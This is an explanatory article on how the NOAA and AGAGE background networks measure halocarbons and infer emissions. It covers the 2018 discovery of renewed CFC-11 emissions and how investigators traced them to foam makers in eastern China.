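# Background monitoring networks and the harms they find without looking for them

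## What background networks measure and how they infer emissions

A background monitoring network is a set of stations, mostly on remote coasts, islands and mountains, that measure the general state of the air to common standards over decades. Two of these networks track halocarbons, which are mostly synthetic gases whose molecules contain carbon bonded to chlorine, fluorine or bromine. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one, and a consortium of universities and research institutes runs the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). Their staff record how much of each gas clean air contains and calculate global emissions from that record, without inspecting factories. In 2018, these routine measurements revealed new emissions of CFC-11, a gas that every country had agreed to phase out by 2010.

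CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a group of gases that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs hardly react in the lower atmosphere, so they reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light splits them there, and the freed chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from much of that light. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, restricts the production and consumption of nearly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals, on separate timetables for developed and developing countries, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary, *The Montreal Protocol*. The original treaty required only a 50% cut in CFC production. According to NOAA's summary, amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a phase-out instead, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

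The treaty counts what countries make and use but does not limit emissions. *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases* (Western, Rigby and colleagues, 2025), the latest account of AGAGE's methods, explains that emissions continue after a phase-out because old appliances and foams still leak the gases they contain. This remaining stock is called the "bank". Some factories may also still legally make a controlled gas as raw material for other chemicals. Small emissions of a phased-out gas are therefore not enough to prove a breach. A breach shows up only when emissions exceed what the bank and exempt production could plausibly leak, so detecting one requires a good estimate of total emissions.

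### How the two networks began

NOAA's programme started in 1977 with air from five remote sites: Point Barrow in Alaska, Niwot Ridge in Colorado, Mauna Loa in Hawaii, American Samoa and the South Pole. According to NOAA's *HATS Flask Sampling Program*, staff filled pairs of small steel flasks every week, and a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analysed the air for nitrous oxide, CFC-11 and CFC-12. By June 2015 the programme was collecting flasks from 16 sites. By 2021 the wider network, which includes on-site instruments, measured more than 40 gases at more than 30 locations, according to *The NOAA Halocarbons and other Trace Species*, a page from NDACC, an allied consortium of atmospheric observatories.

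AGAGE began in 1978 with a narrower aim, to measure how long CFCs survive in the atmosphere. Chemists suspected that CFCs harmed the ozone layer, but the harm depended on the molecules' lifetime, and sceptics kept proposing processes that might remove them near the ground. The founders called the project the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment. *Monitoring the atmosphere, changing the world* (MIT, 2018) reports that the chemical industry paid for the work at first, because it wanted to have replacements ready if governments banned its existing products; NASA later became the main funder. Instruments at four stations measured five gases four times a day: CFC-11, CFC-12, nitrous oxide and two chlorinated solvents.

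Industry figures gave the approximate amount of each synthetic gas that had gone into the air. If the measured amount grew more slowly than those figures implied, the difference was the amount destroyed. Dividing the amount in the air by the amount destroyed each year gave the gas's atmospheric lifetime. Within three years the team had concluded that most of the ozone-depleting gases end up in the stratosphere. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon thanked the network at its fortieth anniversary for sparing researchers from having to examine the proposed removal processes one at a time.

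The experiment later expanded beyond its original question. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) traces its growth to ten primary stations and three affiliated ones. AGAGE now publishes measurements of 45 compounds, and Western and colleagues derive global emissions for 42 of them from the seven stations with the least polluted air and long records. So few stations can be used for global estimates because these gases last long enough for winds to mix them widely. *AGAGE*, a page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists the institutions involved in the stations and laboratories, including NASA, MIT, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, the University of Bristol, CSIRO itself and partners in Switzerland, Norway, Italy, Korea, China and Japan.

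### From a sample of air to a number

Both networks report mole fractions, the share of air molecules that are a given gas. CFC-11 averaged 230 parts per trillion (ppt) in 2016, or 230 molecules in every trillion. To measure such small amounts, the laboratories use gas chromatography. A stream of inert gas pushes the sample through a long, narrow tube with a coating or packing inside. Some compounds cling to this material more than others, so they leave the tube at different times, and a detector records a peak for each. The peak's timing identifies the gas, and its size gives the amount.

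The early detectors responded to molecules that readily capture electrons, as CFCs do. AGAGE's main instrument today, the Medusa, first freezes the trace gases out of two litres of air at about −165 °C, which removes the nitrogen and oxygen that would overwhelm their signals. The chromatograph then separates the gases, and a mass spectrometer breaks their molecules into charged fragments and sorts these by mass. For CFC-11, precision is typically 0.2%, or about half a part per trillion.

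NOAA's flasks and AGAGE's automated stations have different strengths. A flask site needs little more than a pump and someone to run it, so NOAA can collect air from places as remote as the South Pole and analyse it all in one laboratory. But the air has to stay unchanged in the flask until it reaches Boulder. NOAA found that methyl bromide and several other gases degrade in steel flasks, particularly when the air is dry and stored for a long time. Glass flasks preserve those gases well but contaminate samples with other gases, probably through their seals.

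An AGAGE station analyses the air on site 20 to 36 times a day, depending on the instrument. This is often enough to detect plumes of polluted air that pass over in hours. Weekly flask samples mostly miss these plumes, and the people who fill the flasks try to avoid them anyway. AGAGE's scientists use the plumes only to estimate emissions from regions upwind, and exclude them when estimating global totals.

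Background networks aim to measure the baseline, the level of a gas in air that no nearby source has recently polluted. A station's location helps. Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland, receives clean air off the Atlantic for much of the year and polluted air when the wind blows from Europe. Statistical methods then separate the baseline readings from the polluted ones. In the procedure Western and colleagues describe, each day is analyzed together with the 60 days on either side. The procedure fits a smooth curve to the daily minima and subtracts it to remove the season and the trend. It then measures the scatter using only the readings below the median, which are a better guide to natural variation because nearby sources often push readings up but rarely down. A reading counts as baseline if it lies within three times that scatter of the median. A second pass repeats the test on the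 remaining readings and removes borderline ones next to a polluted one. The average of the readings left in a calendar month is the station's baseline for that month. As a check, Prinn and colleagues run a weather model backwards from every measurement to see where the air had been.

These measurements depend on reference gases kept in a few dozen metal tanks. A chromatograph compares each sample with a reference gas of known composition, so an error in the reference becomes an error in the record. Chemists at Scripps make the primary standards by weighing tiny amounts of each gas into purified air, and they carried out seven such calibrations between 1993 and 2016. They also keep a set of tanks of real air, which they compare with one another every year to catch drift, adding at least one new tank each time. The tanks sent to stations are calibrated against this set, and Scripps tests them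 before and after use. When a station gets a new instrument, it runs the old and new ones side by side for months, sometimes years.

NOAA prepares its own standards, and AGAGE opposes merging the two scales because comparing independent scales reveals errors in them. The two networks' CFC-11 measurements agree closely, with NOAA's values averaging 0.9993 times AGAGE's at four shared sites over 1993–2017. Their carbon tetrachloride measurements agree less well, though the gap shrank from between 3.5 and 4% in the late 1990s to about 1.5% in 2013–2017. Since both networks were sampling the same places, the change must have come from the tanks, flasks or instruments. AGAGE keeps every raw chromatogram, so its staff can recalculate a whole record when they correct a scale.

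### From concentrations to emissions

The step from air to emissions is a mass balance for the whole atmosphere:

E = dB/dt + B/τ

The amount of a gas that people emit in a year must equal the change in the amount in the atmosphere plus the amount that natural processes destroy: E = dB/dt + B/τ. E is the world's emission of the gas, in gigagrams (Gg, thousands of tonnes) per year. B is the burden, the total mass of the gas in the atmosphere, which is calculated from its mole fraction. dB/dt is the change in the burden over a year, and is negative when the gas is declining. τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime in years, so B/τ is the amount destroyed in a year. The founders of AGAGE took E as known and solved for τ, but their successors mostly do the reverse.

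Approximate figures for CFC-11 illustrate this. A level of 230 ppt throughout the atmosphere amounts to roughly 5,500 Gg. Western and colleagues use a lifetime of 55 years, so about 100 Gg disappears each year. If emissions stopped altogether, the total would fall by that 100 Gg, a little under 2%, which is the fastest it could fall. If it falls by only 60 Gg, then 40 Gg was emitted that year. Emissions therefore often appear as a slower decline than expected, which is hard to see on a graph that is still falling.

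If the true lifetime in this example were 50 years, the loss would be 110 Gg a year and every estimate of E would be 10 Gg too low. The error would be nearly the same each year, so a jump in emissions from one year to the next would still be visible. Absolute levels are therefore less certain than changes. Drift in the calibration standard is a more serious problem. If the reference tanks drifted by half a percent a year, the formula would add about 27 Gg a year of emissions that never happened, or hide as much that did.

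A real change in the rate of destruction is more awkward, because in the mass balance it looks just like a change in emissions. Here the two hemispheres help. Most industry lies north of the equator, and air crosses the equator slowly, so the northern hemisphere holds more of an industrial gas than the southern for as long as the emissions continue. Treat each hemisphere as one well-mixed box, let the excess in the north leak south with an exchange time T, and put all the emissions in the north. For a long-lived gas the difference between the two burdens then settles at roughly

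B(north) − B(south) ≈ E × T/2

With T at about one year, emissions of 100 Gg a year sustain a difference of 50 Gg, or about 4 ppt, between the hemispheres. If emissions halve, the difference falls to 2 ppt within a year or two, whereas the global burden takes decades to adjust. The difference depends hardly at all on the gas's lifetime, and a calibration error common to both hemispheres changes a difference of 4 ppt far less than it changes a total of 230 ppt. So if the global decline slows and the north–south difference widens, an increase in emissions is the more likely explanation. This check is less reliable because winds across the equator vary from year to year. Prinn and colleagues recall that readings of one solvent at Samoa varied noticeably with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

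In practice, AGAGE's scientists do both calculations at once, in a model that divides the atmosphere into twelve boxes, with three layers in each of four latitude bands. Each box has a source, a loss and an exchange rate where they apply. Working back from measured concentrations to emissions is called an inversion, and its results are "top-down" estimates. "Bottom-up" estimates add up reported production, use and leakage. The two are not fully independent, because the inversion needs a bottom-up figure as its starting guess. Western and colleagues reduce this dependence by constraining how fast emissions grow but not their absolute size. They also try to avoid starting from popular inventories that may already have been adjusted to fit AGAGE's data, because any agreement would then be circular.

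The twelve-box model does not divide the atmosphere by longitude, so it can estimate total global emissions and their rough split by latitude, but not emissions from individual countries. To estimate those, researchers need detailed wind records and the polluted readings that the baseline procedure discards.

### How far the monitoring is untargeted

Both networks were designed with CFCs in mind. CFC-11 was one of the three gases on NOAA's list in 1977 and one of the five on AGAGE's in 1978, and the designers of AGAGE's predecessor chose their gases because they already suspected them of damaging the ozone layer. But nobody specified in advance a culprit, a country, a date or even an offence to look for, because the measurements began a decade before the Montreal Protocol existed.

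Listed-substance monitoring is the regular measurement of a fixed list of substances, without looking for a particular violation or harm. It can reveal an unexpected trend in a listed gas, but an unlisted gas may pass through the same instrument hundreds of times a month without leaving a usable trace. The mass spectrometers in most Medusas record only chosen fragments, at the times when the listed gases emerge. Prinn and colleagues found that recording fewer kinds of fragment at a time improved the measurement of the scarcest compounds. Recording fewer fragments also makes unlisted gases harder to detect.

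Archive re-analysis lets scientists measure gases that nobody had thought to put on the list when the air was collected. AGAGE's partners have done this with stored air from tanks filled at Cape Grim in Tasmania since 1978. Someone must still think to look for the gas, and it must have survived in the tank, but the resulting record can start years before anyone suspected it.

In non-target screening, the instrument records everything it can detect instead of a fixed list of compounds, and analysts then try to identify the signals that match nothing they know. By 2018 Scripps and the Swiss laboratory Empa were working to refit Medusas with time-of-flight mass spectrometers, which capture the whole range of fragment masses at once and can separate fragments whose masses differ by a small fraction of a unit. The method still misses compounds that slip through the cold trap or stick in the column,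 because they never reach the detector. An unidentified peak is also not evidence of harm until someone works out what compound produced it. Slower, routine measurements are still needed, because a newly identified gas has no trend until someone has measured it for years or found it in old air.

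## The 2018 discovery of new CFC-11 emissions

Governments reported producing 31.8 Gg of CFC-11 in 2002, 2.8 Gg in 2007 and 0.4 Gg in 2010, when the phase-out took full effect. The only large known source was then the bank, the CFC-11 that had been produced but not yet released, most of it in old insulating foam. As the bank ran down, the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen a little faster every year, with the rate of decline approaching about 2% a year, the limit set by the gas's lifetime.

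In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. Stephen Montzka, a scientist at NOAA, led the work, which used the agency's measurements from 12 remote sites. The team estimated that global CFC-11 emissions were 13 ± 5 Gg a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, an increase of about a quarter (± marks one standard deviation). They concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

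### Three signs of an increase

From 2002 to 2012, the global average concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 ppt a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 ppt a year, about half as fast. NOAA's factsheet of the same title (2018) gives an observed decline of 1.1 ppt a year over 2015–2017, against a forecast of 2.5 ppt.

A change of 1 ppt a year is less than half a percent of the CFC-11 in the air, so instrument drift was an obvious possible explanation. But NOAA had three measurement systems, and all of them recorded the slowdown. Two were instruments in its Boulder laboratory that analysed the flasks using different columns and detectors, and the third was a set of automated instruments that sampled the air directly at six of the sites. To check the mass spectrometer's reference gas, the laboratory repeatedly analysed a separate set of eight steel cylinders of real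 air, and estimated that the scale had stayed consistent to within 0.1 ppt from 2010 to 2017.

From 2008 to 2012, a calibration problem made NOAA's electron-capture instruments show CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did. The discrepancy became negligible only when NOAA revised its scale in 2016. An error of that size would look like a change in emissions of about 5 Gg a year, more than a third of the increase that Montzka's team later reported. All three NOAA systems depend on the same weighed standards, so it mattered that AGAGE, which has its own standards, found the increase too. Matt Rigby, who co-wrote the team's paper, noted this in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* soon after the paper was published.

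Montzka and colleagues also found that the excess of CFC-11 in the Northern Hemisphere over the Southern rose by 50% after 2012. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), an assessment for the countries in the Montreal Protocol, gives the difference as 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. CFC-11 had last declined so slowly while the difference was so large in the late 1990s, when factories were still openly producing more than 50 Gg a year.

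Slower mixing of air across the equator could have widened the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres without any new emissions. But it would have done the same for other industrial gases, so the team examined two refrigerants, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a. Their hemispheric differences matched what their emissions would produce if air took about 1.1 years to move between the hemispheres, with no systematic change after 2012. To explain the CFC-11 data without extra emissions, that time would have had to rise to 1.7 years.

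The hemispheric difference is better evidence that emissions rose than of how much they rose. Across the record from 1978 to 2016, the difference was about 0.36 ppt larger for each additional 10 Gg of annual emissions. At that rate, a rise of 13 Gg would have widened the difference by about half a ppt, but it widened by about 1 ppt. The team's more detailed simulations also differed from the measurements. Some produced too much widening and others too little, partly because the result depends on where in the northern hemisphere the gas is released.

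The last piece of evidence came from Mauna Loa, an observatory 3,400 metres up a Hawaiian volcano. In autumn, the wind there sometimes brings pollution from Eurasia, which raises the levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, a solvent, in the air samples. Every autumn from 2009, these two gases tended to be high in the same samples. CFC-11 tended to be high in them too, but only after 2012. The team used a weather model to trace the air in individual samples backwards, and found that air with high readings had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia. Air with a similar history in 2011 had carried extra HCFC-22 but no extra CFC-11.

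A change in the stratosphere could not easily have produced these jumps. It would alter CFC-11 gradually and over wide areas, whereas these were jumps of a few ppt in particular weeks, in the same flasks as jumps in a refrigerant and a solvent. Such small jumps might have gone unnoticed before 2009, when NOAA upgraded the detector and the typical disagreement between two flasks filled together fell from 0.4 to 0.25 ppt. However, the Mauna Loa samples could not provide a reliable estimate of global emissions.

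### From parts per trillion to gigagrams

That figure comes from the mass balance, in which emissions equal the amount destroyed plus the change in the atmospheric burden. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere contains 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so one part per trillion (ppt) is 1.8 × 10⁸ moles. At 137 grams per mole, 1 ppt of CFC-11 weighs about 24.7 Gg, close to the 24 Gg implied by the rounder figures used earlier.

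Montzka and colleagues gave the decline in 2002–2012 as both 2.1 ppt and 0.85% a year, so the average level was about 247 ppt. With their lifetime of 57.5 years, the amount destroyed each year was 247 ppt × 24.7 Gg per ppt ÷ 57.5, or about 106 Gg. The amount in the atmosphere fell by only 2.1 × 24.7, or about 52 Gg a year. Emissions must have supplied the difference of 54 Gg a year, which is the paper's figure.

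For 2014–2016, the sum can run backwards from the published estimate of 67 Gg to the decline that it implies:

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 247 ppt | about 231 ppt |
| Destroyed each year | 106 Gg | 99 Gg |
| Yearly fall in the burden | 52 Gg (2.1 ppt) | 32 Gg (1.3 ppt) |
| Yearly emissions | 54 Gg | 67 Gg |

The annual decline in CFC-11 shrank by 0.8 ppt. Although that is only about a third of one percent of the CFC-11 in the air, it meant that the total amount was falling by 20 Gg a year less than before. About 7 Gg of this difference arose because there was less CFC-11 in the air to be destroyed. The other 13 Gg came from an increase in emissions.

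The decline of 1.0 ppt a year does not belong in this table because it covers mid-2015 to mid-2017. The same calculation with that figure gives about 74 Gg. This hand calculation is cruder than the team's own, which used a three-box model, with one box for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, where nearly all CFC-11 is destroyed. A twelve-box model gave almost the same emissions.

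Assuming an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years instead of 57.5 reduces the estimated increase by less than 1 Gg, so random measurement errors matter more. The team put the uncertainty of each year's global average at 0.1–0.2 ppt, equivalent to 1.5–3 Gg of emissions. With that uncertainty, they could detect an increase of 13 Gg that lasted several years, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 Gg.

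### Other ways to explain the data

The main weakness of the box models was that they used the same air circulation for every year. CFC-11 levels at the ground also depend on how much air moves between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light destroys CFC-11. The depleted air eventually sinks and dilutes the air below. If less of it comes down, levels at the ground fall more slowly even without extra emissions, and the difference appears as emissions in a box model. This was a reasonable concern because a strong El Niño in late 2015 and early 2016 had coincided with the slowdown.

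Montzka's team tested the idea in two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere driven by reconstructions of the actual winds. With the emissions from the box model, simulated CFC-11 matched the observations until 2012 and then declined too slowly. When the team repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year, most of the mismatch disappeared. Unusual winds had therefore contributed to the slowdown, and the box model's emissions estimates were too high because they included some of this effect.

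The team then restored the real winds and held emissions at their 2012 level. CFC-11 declined faster in this simulation than in reality, so the winds could not account for the whole slowdown. The difference between the hemispheres also did not widen in any simulation with constant emissions. Simulations of two related gases, CFC-12 and CFC-113, did not persistently differ from the measurements. The team concluded that emissions had risen, but that their estimate of the rise might be up to 50% too high.

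Later work largely removed that caveat. Chipperfield and colleagues analyzed data from both networks and corrected each year's estimate for the effect of the winds. They compared 2014–2017 with 2008–2012 and again found an increase of 13 Gg a year, now with an uncertainty of ±7 Gg. Without the correction, the two networks' data had given increases of 11 and 17 Gg a year. The corrected estimate is less than two standard deviations from zero, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The case for a real increase is much stronger because the hemispheric difference and the Mauna Loa samples also indicate one.

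Even if emissions had risen, the source could have been old gas leaking from the bank. The standard estimate of the bank was 1,420 Gg in 2008, so emissions of 54 Gg a year meant that just under 4% leaked annually. After seven more years at that rate, about 1,040 Gg would have remained, and emissions of 67 Gg would have required a leak of more than 6%. According to NOAA's factsheet, the leak rate would have had to rise from 3.5% to 7% over ten years. Montzka and colleagues could find no process that would double it. Demolishing old buildings releases some CFC-11, but they expected those emissions to be small, to grow slowly and to appear first in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s. In the United States, emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. Stockpiles outside foam were probably too small to explain a rise.

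Uncertainty about the size of the bank weakens this argument. Chipperfield and colleagues cite a statistical analysis by Lickley and colleagues (2020) that put it anywhere from 1,417 to 2,666 Gg in 2008. If the bank were near the top of that range, a leak of 67 Gg a year would be unremarkable. But a larger bank explains high emissions better than a sudden rise, because foam that has leaked slowly for decades is unlikely to start leaking faster all over the world within two years. Lickley and colleagues' larger bank accounted for much of the CFC-11 emissions, but not for the increase after 2012.

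By-product formation was harder to exclude. CFC-11 can form by accident when factories add fluorine to chlorinated methanes, for instance to make HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be fairly small, and thought that factories would capture most of the gas and recycle or destroy it. They had no measurements to support this, which makes it their weakest reason for rejecting a rival explanation. Natural sources are easier to exclude because, according to Chipperfield and colleagues, air trapped in polar snow before factories made CFC-11 in quantity contains no detectable amount of it.

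Montzka's team therefore inferred new production by ruling out other explanations. In *Emissions of an ozone-destroying chemical are rising again* (2018), the NOAA press release that accompanied the paper, Montzka said that someone was most likely producing the gas, but that his team did not know whether they were making it for some purpose or "inadvertently as a side product". Either way, the treaty requires governments to report all CFC production, including by-products, and they had reported practically none.

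### Why the discovery took five years

Emissions began to rise after 2012, but the team did not submit its paper until 7 November 2017. *Nature* accepted it on 19 March 2018 and published it online on 16 May. Peer review and publication took about six months of the roughly five years between the start of the rise and the paper's release.

Much of the rest was probably unavoidable. There was little to see in the first year. The three-box model estimated emissions at 51 Gg in 2012 and 59 ± 5 Gg in 2013, while the twelve-box model showed a rise of less than 1 Gg. Both models gave 69 Gg for 2014, but the team's method needed measurements up to the middle of the following year, so nobody could have calculated that figure before mid-2015.

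In 2015 several long-lived gases, including CFC-11, declined more slowly or grew faster than usual, perhaps because of a shift in exchange with the stratosphere. Someone with data only up to then could reasonably have attributed CFC-11's slow decline to the weather. In 2016 the other gases returned to their usual trends, while CFC-11 went on declining slowly. The team could not calculate emissions for 2016 until mid-2017, a few months before it submitted the paper.

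The new emissions may also have been harder to recognise because CFC-11 had already failed to follow forecasts for a decade. Forecasters had expected its decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as production ended and the bank emptied, but it did not. Emissions stayed close to 54 Gg a year for a decade while reported production fell from 31.8 Gg to 0.3 Gg. The official ozone assessments kept revising their forecasts, but Chipperfield and colleagues found that all four that preceded the discovery had underestimated emissions in 2012–2016.

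Montzka and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing emissions after 2012 with the observed average for 2002–2012 instead of with a forecast. Their finding therefore did not depend on an estimate of the bank, but it covered only the change after 2012. Emissions from any unreported CFC-11 production in the 2000s would have been part of the baseline. The older gap could have come from such production or from an underestimated bank, and the measurements alone cannot distinguish between them.

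The size of the excess also depends on the baseline. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that emissions from 2012 to 2019 exceeded the 2008–2012 average by a total of 70 Gg. Relative to the decline expected after the phase-out, the total excess was 120–440 Gg, depending on how quickly the bank was actually releasing CFC-11.

### How much harm the emissions could do

EFCTC, a trade group for European fluorocarbon producers, agreed that someone should find the source and stop it. But in its comment on the paper, it put the extra emissions at about 1% of the chlorine in the stratosphere and said they would have no significant effect on ozone recovery "even if they were to continue at the current level".

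Montzka had made a different argument when the paper came out, saying in NOAA's press release that the damage should be minor if someone found and controlled the source soon, but that recovery could be substantially delayed otherwise. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who was not involved in the work, called the source "rogue production" in an interview with the Associated Press (2018) and said that it would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer if it continued.

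Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the emissions with. They are small compared with all the chlorine in the stratosphere, but recovery depends on how fast chlorine leaves the atmosphere, and its total was falling by only a small fraction each year. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the slower decline of CFC-11 had cut the yearly fall in total chlorine by around 3 ppt, or about 22%. CFC-11 also accumulates. If an extra 13 Gg a year continued indefinitely, the atmosphere would eventually hold about 750 Gg more CFC-11 than it otherwise would. That is 30 ppt of CFC-11, or about 90 ppt of chlorine, since each molecule carries three chlorine atoms.

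EFCTC's claim about continued emissions is harder to judge, because it depends on what "continue" means and how long a delay counts as significant. Chipperfield and colleagues found that every 1,000 Gg of CFC-11 delays the return of ozone to its 1980 level by about three years globally, and by four to seven years over Antarctica in September. At those rates, an extra 13 Gg a year for forty years, or 520 Gg in total, would delay recovery by about a year and a half globally and by two to four years over Antarctica.

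The assessments that predicted long delays used a different scenario, in which total emissions stay at 67 Gg a year instead of falling as the bank empties. The gap between the two scenarios grows every year and totals about 2,000 Gg between 2020 and 2060, an average of about 50 Gg a year. With constant emissions, ozone-depleting chlorine would return to its 1980 level about 7 years late in the middle latitudes and 20 years late over Antarctica. Emissions would stay constant only if someone kept making enough CFC-11 to offset the decline in leaks from old foam.

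EFCTC's figure also left out gas that had not yet escaped. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that if manufacturers were using the new CFC-11 to make insulating foam, only 25–45% of it would escape during production and installation. The rest would stay in the foam and leak out over decades, so the 13 Gg entering the air each year could have required producing two to four times as much.

CFC-11 emissions fell back towards their earlier level in 2019. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the excess of 120–440 Gg emitted up to that point would make the Antarctic ozone hole recover 0.5 to 3.1 years later than it otherwise would, and the ozone layer as a whole 0.4 to 1.3 years later.

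## Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China and what followed

Montzka's team could trace the new CFC-11 only as far as eastern Asia. Air takes days to cross the Pacific to Mauna Loa, and pollution from several countries mixes on the way. To identify the country, scientists needed frequent measurements close to the sources, and two stations already provided them. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, is part of AGAGE. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs the other, on Hateruma, a small island east of Taiwan. Both lie downwind of China for part of the year, and both had measured CFC-11 since before the rise began.

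In May 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the extra gas in these records came from eastern mainland China. They estimated that the region emitted 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg a year in 2008–2012 and 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2014–2017, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), all four of the team's calculations showed the largest changes in those two provinces, but two stations were too few to locate the sources more precisely.

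### From pollution spikes to a map of emissions

After 2012, polluted air from China produced larger spikes in Gosan's CFC-11 record. But spikes also grow when the wind blows more directly from a source, or when a shallow layer of air traps pollution near the ground, so the team had to separate changes in the weather from changes in emissions.

The researchers used two models that simulate how winds carry gases: NAME, from the UK's Met Office, and FLEXPART, which is widely used in research. For each measurement, the model releases many imaginary particles at the station and traces them backwards through the recorded weather. Any particle that passes close to the ground over a factory would have picked up some of the factory's gas. Counting the passes near the ground over each patch of land gives the station's sensitivity to that patch, meaning how many ppt its reading would rise if the patch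 emitted one more gigagram a year.

Emissions can be calculated from the sensitivities, as in this invented example with only two source regions, A and B. On Monday the air has passed over A alone, with a sensitivity of 0.5 ppt for each gigagram a year, and the station reads 5 ppt above the baseline, so A emits 10 Gg a year. On Tuesday the air has passed over both regions, with sensitivities of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and the station reads 2.4 ppt above the baseline. A accounts for 2 ppt of this, which leaves 0.4 ppt for B, so B emits 1 Gg a year.

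A real inversion has many more patches and thousands of readings, and both the readings and the simulated winds contain errors. No set of emissions fits everything exactly. Instead, the calculation looks for emissions that fit the readings well without straying too far from a starting guess. In its simplest form, it minimises

J = Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ xⱼ)² / σᵢ² + Σⱼ (xⱼ − pⱼ)² / sⱼ²

Here yᵢ is a reading above the baseline, xⱼ is the unknown emission from a patch, pⱼ is the starting guess for that emission, and Hᵢⱼ is the sensitivity of the reading to the patch. The analysts choose σᵢ based on the error they expect in the reading and the simulated winds, and sⱼ based on how little they trust the guess. The first sum grows when the emissions fail to reproduce the measurements, and the second grows when the emissions depart from the guess.

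The measurements largely determine the emissions estimate for a patch if air from it often reaches the station. Otherwise, the estimate stays close to the initial guess and contains little information. Rigby's team therefore counted only emissions from the part of China that the two stations could observe well. This area, "eastern mainland China", holds about 35% of the country's population.

Four research groups each ran their own inversion, two with the transport model NAME and two with FLEXPART. They handled errors differently, and one group estimated the size of the errors from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one group's choices produced the increase. The agreement is weaker evidence against errors in the measurements or the simulated winds, because all four groups used the same two stations and relied on only two models between them. The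 starting guess about where emissions occurred seems to have mattered little. The groups first assumed that emissions were spread evenly over land. When they later repeated the work with more years of data, they assumed that emissions followed population, and the totals remained consistent.

The team estimated the increase at 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year. That is a little over two standard deviations from zero, so the increase was probably real, but its size was quite uncertain.

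### How much of the global rise this explains

The usual estimate is that eastern China accounted for 40–60% of the global rise, or more. The range comes mostly from uncertainty about the global figure. Before any correction for the winds, its central estimate was 11 Gg a year in one network's data and 17 Gg in the other's. The team's central estimate for eastern China, 7 Gg a year, is 64% of the smaller figure and 41% of the larger. The low end of the team's range, 4 Gg, would be 24% of the larger figure.

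The words "or more" are there because the two stations detect little of what the rest of China emits. Any increase in CFC-11 emissions from factories in the west or south would be part of the global increase but not of the 7 Gg.

The location of 4 to 10 Gg a year of emissions therefore remained unknown. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other eastern Asian country, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Much of the world has no station close enough to detect such an increase. The unusual winds described earlier could also have inflated the global estimates, so part of the missing amount may never have been emitted.

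### Why the team suspected new production

Eastern China had a large stock of old foam, so the extra CFC-11 could have leaked from demolished buildings. Rigby told Caixin that his team had considered this. Earlier forecasts had allowed for a wave of demolition, but they predicted a smaller increase for the whole world over about 20 years than his team found in eastern China within four or five. He thought demolition might contribute but could not account for the full rise.

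This argument relies on forecasts of how old foam behaves, and such forecasts had been wrong about CFC-11 before. Better evidence came later from two other gases, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. Factories make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces one of the four chlorine atoms in each molecule with fluorine. Some molecules exchange a second chlorine atom and become CFC-12. A factory that makes CFC-11 is therefore likely to leak some carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, whereas old CFC-11 foam should not release more of either.

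When the research groups extended their 2019 inversion to cover emissions through that year, they looked for both gases in the Gosan and Hateruma records. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Carbon tetrachloride would be weak evidence by itself, because other chemical plants also emit it. But the sequence is what one would expect if factories stopped making CFC-11 first and foam makers then used up their supplies.

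### Investigators and reporters find the foam makers

The atmospheric measurements located the emissions to within a province or two but could not show who was using the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, began looking for the users soon after the first *Nature* paper appeared in May 2018. According to UPI (2018), its researchers searched online for businesses that made polyurethane foam or sold the ingredients, and found 25. They spoke to owners or operators at 21 of these, and 18 admitted using CFC-11.

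EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) stated that the 18 companies were spread over ten provinces and used CFC-11 to make foam insulation, mainly for buildings. Foam makers need a blowing agent, a liquid that turns to gas as the plastic sets and fills it with bubbles, and CFC-11 does this well. Company executives told the investigators that using it was common practice in the industry. According to Caixin, EIA used their accounts and market data to estimate that China had emitted 10–12 Gg of CFC-11 a year between 2012 and 2017.

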